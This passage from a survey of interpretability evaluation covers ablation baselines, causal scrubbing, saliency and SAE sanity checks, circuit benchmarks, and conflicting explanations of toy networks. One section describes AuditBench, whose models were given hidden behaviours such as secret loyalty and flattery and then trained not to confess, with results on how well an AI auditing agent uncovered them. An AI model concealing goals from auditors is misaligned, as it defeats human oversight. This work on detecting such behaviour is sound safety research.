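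| Change to the experiment | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ignore the token positions in the circuit's description | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
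| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, with particular connections at particular positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

The last row of the table involves no change to the model. Suppose the model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the sentences' individual percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. On real sentences, individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's gap was sometimes close to zero. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, so a circuit can match the model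 on average but fail on many individual sentences.

The type of ablation also determines the baseline. In a task where a model must name an athlete's sport from three options, mean ablation of the whole model reduces accuracy to about 33%, which is chance level. Resampling reduces it to 0%, because the replacement activations come from an athlete who plays a different sport.

Even a model with a known circuit may not show which ablation is right, because what belongs in the circuit can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues found this in tiny transformers compiled from written instructions. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit has to include this connection under zeroing, which destroys the position information, but can leave it out under resampling, which preserves it. Earlier researchers had tested three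 circuit-finding programs that resample, or approximate resampling, against the answer that zeroing gives. The programs seemed to make mistakes, but their results perfectly matched the answer that resampling gives.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if they take that behavior for granted. This justifies some of the variation in scores, but not all of it. For example, the order of averaging has nothing to do with what the circuit is for.

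### States that no input produces

Overwriting a part can put the rest of a model in a state that never occurs naturally. If we set the toy network's second unit to 5 at age 70, the first unit is still at 20, although for any real age at least one of the two is zero. This state is easy to interpret because the output node only adds. In a large model, an unnatural state might trigger computations that the model never otherwise uses.

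*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions routinely produce unnatural states, only some of which are harmful. In a harmful case, the intervention produces the predicted answer through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Certified patching avoids part of this problem by using only activations that a small region of inputs could produce.

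Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether anyone would notice an intervention working through the wrong mechanism. Without an intervention, the pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, so the models' behaviour was unchanged. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". They trained some interventions to find the activations that control the answer. Where the planted pathways pushed single neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of these trained interventions' successes on the pronoun task came mainly through the pathways.

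On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an overwritten activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying false successes, which tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen did better by checking later parts of the model. They forced each later neuron to stay within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when the hidden pathway drove single neurons out of range, but not reliably when only the combination of values was unusual.

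Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen model, the share was about 30% for one task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the interventions from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. The low share in GPT-2 and Pythia is reassuring, although the check can miss unusual combinations in those models too.

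### Removing words from the input

Researchers use the same idea to test attribution methods, by deleting the words that a method highlights. Let f be a model's confidence in its original prediction, x a text and e the highlighted words. The two usual scores are

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)
comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e).

Comprehensiveness is the drop in a model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and a higher score is better. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

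A review with words missing looks different from a whole one, and a model can be built to exploit the difference. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this by adding a detector that recognises whether a text is whole, only the highlighted words, or only the leftovers. For whole texts, their system returned the original model's prediction. For highlighted words it reported full confidence in the predicted label, and for leftovers it reported none. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of one attribution method from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the accuracy of predictions on whole reviews. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that the best real method had scored without the detector.

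Hsia and colleagues showed that the scores depend heavily on how a model processes altered texts, which may have little to do with how it processes intact ones. They gamed the scores deliberately, and their result doesn't suggest that ordinary models do anything similar.

A well-known remedy is to retrain the model after deleting the highest-ranked features from both the training data and the test data, then measure how far accuracy falls. Because the new model has learned from inputs without those features, unfamiliar inputs can't explain the fall. The objection, which Hsia and colleagues repeat, is that this tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a loan model uses income in dollars and ignores a second column with the same income in euros. An attribution method that ranks the dollar column first is right, but the retrained model would use the euro column instead and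 lose no accuracy, so the test would count against the method.

### Causal scrubbing

Most ablations test whether a part matters, but an explanation usually also describes what the part computes. Causal scrubbing tests this too. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph of steps and matches each step to a part of the model. The test then works backwards from the output:

1. Choose an input at random.
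2. For each part in the explanation, find other inputs for which the explanation gives that part the same value, and pick one of them at random.
3. Compute the part's activation from that input, and repeat the procedure for everything in the explanation that feeds into the part.
4. For parts that the explanation calls unimportant, use any random input.
5. Compare the scrambled model's performance with the original's.

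If the explanation is right, the swaps should not change the score. Suppose the claim is that the toy network's second unit only signals whether a person is under 50. Then replacing a person of 40 with a person of 32 should make no difference to the unit's effect. But the unit outputs 10 at age 40 and 18 at age 32, so the swap raises the score from 0.2 to 0.36 and the claim fails. Zeroing the unit would not have exposed the mistake, because zeroing changes the score only for people under 50, which is also what would happen if the claim were true.

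Redwood Research reports results on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss (its error on the task) and 0% is the loss with the labels shuffled. In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and together they recovered 72%. Because a more detailed explanation allows more swaps, it has more chances to fail, so 72% for a detailed explanation may be more impressive than 88% for a vague one.

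The team used the method to test a simple account of the induction circuit, in which two attention heads continue a repeated sequence. On text where induction was likely to help, this account recovered only 35% of performance. The team raised this to 86% by revising the account, for example to let the second head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

An explanation can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing doesn't show which one a part detects. An explanation can also look better than it is if it leaves out parts that work against the behaviour, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's score.

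Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, later wrote that the method gives the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for, but that its main contribution was negative. In Shlegeris's view, nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and the low scores helped persuade the team to give up this kind of research. Another researcher replied that the method had been fairly successful on small models, including networks that do modular arithmetic.

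### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm by making the same swap in the network and the algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of symbols are alike, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, and compares the results.

For the input A A B C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". For D E F F, the left pair doesn't match. If a researcher copies the left result from the algorithm's run on the second input into its run on the first, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "yes". The researcher then does the same in the network, copying the activations that supposedly hold the left result from the second run into the first. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", the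 swap supports the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

Networks often spread a result over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map to find it. The map converts the activations into separate variables, then converts them back after the swap. When a network and an algorithm match in this way, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger et al. (2025) describe patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis in the same terms.

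How much the method shows depends on how the map is restricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. They assume, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible output. Roughly, a powerful enough map can recover the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and choose new activations that make the network produce that answer. The researcher may then credit the network with a computation that the map performed.

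Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. With a flexible map, they found perfect agreement between an algorithm for the indirect-object task and language models with random weights. When they used linear maps, agreement rose roughly as the model's performance did, and came close to perfect only after full training.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. But their trained maps scored well on fresh examples, so the problem can also arise in practice. Using only linear maps avoids it, but assumes that networks store information linearly, which is often a good approximation but not always true. A researcher who reports high agreement therefore needs to state and justify the kind of map used.

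### Necessary, readable, repairable, but not transferable

Quirke asked in June 2026 whether several weaker tests together could establish an attention head's role. The study used five kinds of question, such as arithmetic and dates, on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke looked for heads that were more necessary for one kind of question than for others, whose activations revealed what the question was, and whose restoration repaired the damage from removing them. As a final test, Quirke moved a head's activation into a prompt that required a different computation.

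The clock-time head described earlier failed this test, which is typical. Quirke's main results include eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests with a repair at the prompt, but none passed the fourth. In Llama, for example, restoring one head repaired all the damage on questions about digits, but moving its activation to another prompt changed the log-probability of the answer it should have carried over by only 0.001.

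A negative result like this could mean that the transfer method doesn't work, so Quirke tried it on internal states known to be portable. One such state raised Qwen's success rate on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. The method overrode an instruction in one tiny transformer, but two others trained in the same way never formed a state that could be used to test it. The test that the heads failed might therefore be unable to detect success in this setting, and Quirke says that portable states may still exist.

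Transfer is also a demanding standard. A head that helps add two times might work only with other heads that are active in addition prompts, and moving it alone would then have no effect.

### What a well-reported ablation supports

For the indirect-object circuit, a full report might read:

In sentences from 15 templates, we replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit, at each token position, with its mean over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. We left the MLP blocks running. The average gap between the right and wrong names was 87% of the original. We calculated this percentage from the average gaps, not from the gaps for single sentences.

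This evidence supports a claim about the effect of one intervention on one measure over one set of sentences. It doesn't show that these heads are the only possible circuit. The report would be better if it included the spread across sentences and the worst cases, as Miller and colleagues recommend, and results for at least one other replacement value. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) also suggests repeating a patching experiment on several sets of prompts, and warns that changing the measure can change how the components rank by importance.

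A researcher who removes a part and sees no change should report which other parts were still running, since one of them may have compensated. Practical uses of a result also need their own tests. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that where patching locates a fact in a language model doesn't predict which layer is best to edit, so an engineer who wants to correct the fact has to try the edit.

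## Testing predictions against controls and known answers

An analyst can also test an explanation without changing the model. They run the model on a sample of inputs, fit a simple rule to the results, and check whether the rule predicts the outputs for new inputs. This doesn't require access to the weights, so outsiders who can only query the model can do it.

For the toy network, suppose everyone in the sample is between 50 and 70. The rule "the score is zero at 50 and each year adds 0.02" fits them all exactly, and it will fit anyone else in that age range. But at age 30 it predicts 0.02·(30 − 50) = −0.4, while the network gives 0.4. The test inputs therefore have to cover the whole declared domain, including ages outside the range used to find the rule.

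Random sampling from the whole domain quickly finds common errors but can miss rare ones. Ten random ages from 30 to 70 have a 99.9% chance of including at least one under 50, which would expose this rule. If the network had a spike between 61 and 62, ten random ages would have only a 22% chance of hitting it. When 300 random inputs all agree with a rule, the analyst can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of inputs drawn in the same way. For a language model with millions of users, 1% of prompts is still a lot, and people who try to misuse the model don't choose their prompts at random.

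### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Researchers also test descriptions like "this neuron responds to pets" by using them to predict when the neuron will activate. A large model has too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so one language model usually reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a description. A second language model, given only the description, predicts which other texts will activate the neuron. A score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

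*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that most of the many ways to compute this score have serious blind spots. Its opening example has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it (recall) | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron (precision) | Intersection over union |
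|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The description "animal" is too general but gets a perfect score on recall, while "dog" and "cat" are too specific but get perfect scores on precision. Intersection over union is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on this measure.

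Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. In the missing-labels test, they took a correct description and randomly deleted half of the labels showing where the concept was present. In the extra-labels test, they randomly added false labels until the total had about doubled. Both changes make the description worse, so its score should fall. A measure passed if the score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, first with neurons from real networks and then with simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives some of the results for real networks.

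| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% of neurons | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

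The other three measures that passed were cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the failures happen because many neurons rarely activate. Suppose a neuron activates on 10 of 100,000 texts, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the activations it predicts are wrong, but its accuracy is 99.99% because it correctly predicts no activation on the other 99,980 texts. Its intersection over union is 50%.

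The fifth row of the table matters most in practice. Many researchers save money by scoring a description on the most strongly activating texts and a few random ones. This makes correlation behave more like recall, so it rewards descriptions that are too general. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why the GPT-4 descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested had originally scored so highly.

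In a second experiment, they used neurons whose concepts are known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, recall scored 0.67, and a version of correlation that uses only ranks scored 0.09.

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. Even a perfect description of this kind covers only what activates a neuron, and the rest of the model may hardly use the neuron's output.

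### Saliency maps and random weights

A high score means little until someone has tried the same method on a control, a case where a sound method should find nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known control in this field in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the model has learned. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and checked whether the maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

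The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It also computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, and its maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

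Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. Someone who only looked at the pictures would probably have missed this. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately when the comparison included the signs, and much more slowly when it ignored them.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) later proved that a method can get an almost perfect result on this test by producing random noise, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. The test therefore favours noisy methods, such as the plain gradient.

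They also argued that a correct map should sometimes survive the randomisation. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate map will show the lake as irrelevant both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer may change the output little. When Binder and colleagues tested methods by covering parts of each image, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than both on random weights.

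The outcome of the random-weight test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the right region to highlight was known. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on this task. The test is still useful as a warning that a method may be ignoring the model, but it is a poor way to rank methods.

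### The choice of baseline

Attributions from methods such as integrated gradients depend on the choice of baseline, and the results of tests that cover part of an input depend on what replaces that part. In the toy network, moving the baseline age from 50 to 40 changes the attribution for a person of 60 from 0.2 to 0, and a baseline of 30 or 70 makes it −0.2. All of these values are correct, since a 60-year-old has a higher score than someone of 50 and a lower score than someone of 70. But the claim "age raised this person's score" is incomplete unless the analyst also gives the baseline age.

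For images, a common baseline is a completely black image. A pixel that is black doesn't differ from this baseline, so integrated gradients gives it a score of zero. If a model recognises a black cat by its fur, the map will leave out the fur.

The tests have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues filled the covered regions from a blurred copy of the image, because this looks more natural than a grey square. But blurring hardly changes a smooth surface, so their test would show little effect there even if the model relied on that surface. A test can also favour a method that uses the same baseline. For example, replacing the 60-year-old's age with 50 changes the score by 0.2. This matches the attribution for a baseline of 50 and makes the attribution for a baseline of 40 look wrong.

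### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. Researchers therefore often describe features that they extract with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant and each dⱼ is a fixed direction, also a list of numbers. The amounts zⱼ vary with the input. There are many more directions than entries in x, but training keeps almost all of the amounts at zero for any one input. The hope is that each direction stands for one concept, such as legal language, and that zⱼ measures how strongly it is present.

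In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and then tried to recognise where each feature was active. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's representation with fresh noise every time it appeared. The scores were then close to chance, so the scoring could separate good descriptions from bad ones.

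The descriptions of the random networks' features could still be accurate. For example, one feature in an untrained network was active on the word "papers" and was described that way. A random network gives the same token the same starting representation each time, and enough of that representation remains after the random layers for an SAE to find it. The control shows that a high score isn't evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference with another measure. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few.

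Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and trained SAEs in which some parts had to stay at or near their random starting values. The best of these scored 0.87 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 in a test of how well a single feature can detect a concept such as sentiment, and 0.73 and 0.72 in a test of editing facts, such as making the model say that Paris is in Japan.

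These comparisons probably make SAEs look worse than they are. The closest matches to ordinary SAEs come mostly from a version whose directions could move during training, as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more, so training could determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length. When the directions couldn't move at all, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, well below the ordinary SAE's 0.72 to 0.74. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the part that decides when each feature is active, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7. But fixed random directions matched ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts in at least one setting, where both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often match a concept by luck.

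Small differences between scores may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For automated descriptions, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.016 to be reliably different. By that standard the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, although Korznikov and colleagues used different SAEs. Two other measures in the same widely used set of tests were much less reliable. Both remove features and measure the effect on a classifier. At one setting, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

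### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has similar problems, and proposes testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

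The simplest alternative is that a random network would have done as well. The researcher makes many copies of the model with random weights, runs the whole analysis on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the model) / (1 + number of random copies).

If 2 of 100 random copies match the model's score, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. Twenty copies are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none matches the model's score.

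The paper applies this to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer predicted much better than chance whether a film review was positive, but when compared with 100 random copies, no layer was significantly better than a random network. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is available in the tokens themselves and survives the random layers, so beating chance is not evidence that the model computed anything.

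Earlier researchers had found that probes can read a place's location from a language model's activations, and had suggested that the model contains a map of the world. A third experiment tested this with a different control, keeping Pythia's trained token representations and randomising only the layers above them. The token representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and the output of the random layers accounted for about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the trained layers do add some geographical structure, but much of the "map" is already in the token representations.

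Other controls include shuffling the labels, rotating the activations at random, and using a partly trained version of the model. Each rules out a different alternative, so the choice should depend on the claim. Comparison with a random network is necessary to show that the model learned to represent academic writing, but not to show that a feature is active on the word "papers". The paper calls this comparison a low bar, because an explanation can pass it against every random network and still be only one of several that fit.

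### Networks with a planted answer

Controls show whether a method finds things that aren't there, and researchers test whether it finds what is there by building a system with a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding together random directions, about 20 at a time out of 3,200, and trained four kinds of SAE to recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. So an SAE can reproduce activations fairly well even when its features are mostly wrong.

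*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the main benchmark for circuits. It covers four tasks, including the indirect-object task, and uses four ordinary language models plus one that the team trained to implement a known circuit. On that model, a method ranks all the connections by importance, and its score is the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the known circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it.

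The ordinary models have no known answer, so there the benchmark relies on patching. Mueller and colleagues calculate

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty),

where each term is the model's preference for the right answer and "empty" means that every component has been patched. They repeat this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of their two measures rewards high faithfulness, so a circuit that scores 1.2 beats one that scores 1. The other measures the distance from 1, so the same circuit loses 0.2. The first suits someone who wants the parts that help with a task. The second suits someone who wants the whole mechanism, including parts like the heads in GPT-2 small that work against the right name.

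Mueller and colleagues also tested methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Methods that learn from labelled examples did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods helped to find circuits, and non-linear methods greatly improved the results for finding variables. The result for non-linear methods needs a control, because Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough non-linear map can find almost any variable, even in a random network.

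### Models with a planted trait

Other researchers plant a behaviour in a model and test whether an auditor can discover it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

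The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which made the audited model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%.

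Tools that read or change the model's activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. SAEs helped little on any kind of model. Some tools produced relevant evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent used them too rarely, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or didn't draw the right conclusion from it. The results therefore depend on both the tool and the agent, and a better agent might get more out of the same tool.

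A common objection to all these tests is that planted structure may be easier to find than natural structure. AuditBench supports this, because success depended heavily on how the model acquired the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits on models trained on documents, but it was only modestly better than chat on the other models, and most of that advantage disappeared when models were trained more strongly not to confess. A behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training might be harder to find than any of these, or it might be easier because nobody would have trained the model to hide it.

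The objection applies mainly when an SAE passes the test. Korznikov and colleagues point out that their artificial data is simpler than real activations because its features occur independently. An SAE that recovers those features might still fail on a real model, but one that can't recover them is unlikely to do better on a real model.

Auditing exercises also need controls. All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Anyone who relies on such an audit needs to know this rate too, and could estimate it by including some unmodified models without telling the auditor.

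## When two analysts reach different explanations

In 2023, two research groups published different explanations of the same kind of small network, trained on the same task. Both groups supported their explanations with ablations, and both papers passed peer review.

Each network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The shuffles form a group, which is roughly a set of reversible operations where combining any two gives another member of the set. Addition modulo 113 also forms a group. The shuffle networks resemble the one that Nanda and colleagues explained with rotations, except that they have a single layer of ReLU neurons and no attention.

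### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the network with matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each shuffle has a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer by multiplying this product by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adding up the numbers on the diagonal of the resulting matrix.

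The simplest such matrices are 5×5 grids with a single 1 in each row and column. With these, the diagonal sum is the number of cards that the candidate and the right answer put in the same place. The right answer scores 5, and a candidate with two cards swapped scores 3. The network mainly uses a 4×4 version, which lowers every score by 1.

Chughtai and colleagues found that these matrices, together with a simpler signal for whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. When they removed the part of the neurons' activations that matched the product of the 4×4 matrices, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the parts their account treats as noise did no harm.

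Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) but found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the even-or-odd signal. They found neurons that track where single cards go. Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined shuffle moves the top card to the bottom. It does if the first shuffle puts the top card in the place from which the second shuffle fills the bottom. The neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, reverses the sign of the first shuffle's value, and adds the two values. If both shuffles point to place 2, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second shuffle fills the bottom from place 1, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2 and the neuron fires. Its firing rules out every combined shuffle that moves the top card to the bottom.

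The set of all shuffles that move one particular card to one particular place is a coset. With five cards there are 25 such sets, and ruling out enough of them leaves a single answer. A ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network also needs neurons with the opposite signs.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks, and in 126 of them, removing the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern left the accuracy unchanged. They also predicted the effects of several interventions. For example, they correctly predicted that reversing the sign of one input's values would ruin the network's performance, because the sums would no longer cancel, and that reversing both would do no harm.

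The output scores could not settle the dispute, because the two explanations predict nearly the same scores. If the network counts the cosets a candidate shares with the right answer, it is again counting the cards in the same place.

### How far the dispute was resolved

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the missing control by applying the same interventions to networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group has no useful cosets, so those networks must work without them.

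| Change to the network | Accuracy on shuffles | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' values | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace each ReLU with an absolute value | 100%, with lower loss | 99.88%, with lower loss |

The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was weak evidence for it, since networks without cosets pass too.

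Wu and colleagues then showed that the matrix pattern and the coset pattern occur in the same neurons. The 4×4 matrices rearrange five particular points the way a shuffle rearranges five cards. Each neuron works with a pair of these points, and the network needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs. This explains why networks learn these matrices more often than another set of the same size, which would need ten points and therefore 100 neurons. Neither earlier group had worked out exactly how the neurons combine.

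To test the new explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a compact proof of a network's minimum accuracy. They trained 100 networks on the shuffling task. The average guarantee was 50.4%, because about half the networks had guarantees close to 100% and the rest had 0%. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The matrix explanation didn't give a useful guarantee either, because it leaves open how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication.

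A guarantee of 0% doesn't by itself refute an explanation. But Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 visibly departed from the new explanation. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. So they resolved the dispute for only about half of the networks, even though all 100 show both patterns that the earlier groups reported.

Lan and colleagues cite this dispute as a reason to develop auditing standards, and say the two original explanations can't be compared because their methods differed. That seems too harsh, because each group had found a real pattern in the neurons and mistaken it for the whole mechanism.

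### When several explanations fit

The two explanations of the shuffling networks were compatible, but sometimes the evidence fits several incompatible explanations. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit.

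There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is "either input, but not both", and another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These always give the same answer, but their intermediate results can differ. If both inputs are 1, the "either input" step in the first method gives 1, while both "without" steps in the second give 0.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also tried the reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and using interchange interventions to look for each one in the network. They found 159 places where an algorithm matched perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

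As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though not beyond four functions.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two explanations count as different if they place the same algorithm in slightly different sets of neurons. Still, the two XOR algorithms describe different computations, and a perfect score didn't rule out either of them. Choosing the simplest explanation would help a little, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. They also question whether a unique explanation is necessary. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control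 a model, but it isn't enough to support a claim that the model follows one rule and not another.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons analysts reach different explanations. There may be too little data to tell the explanations apart, in which case it helps to restrict which explanations are allowed. Or the network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient, in which case researchers need more targeted interventions.

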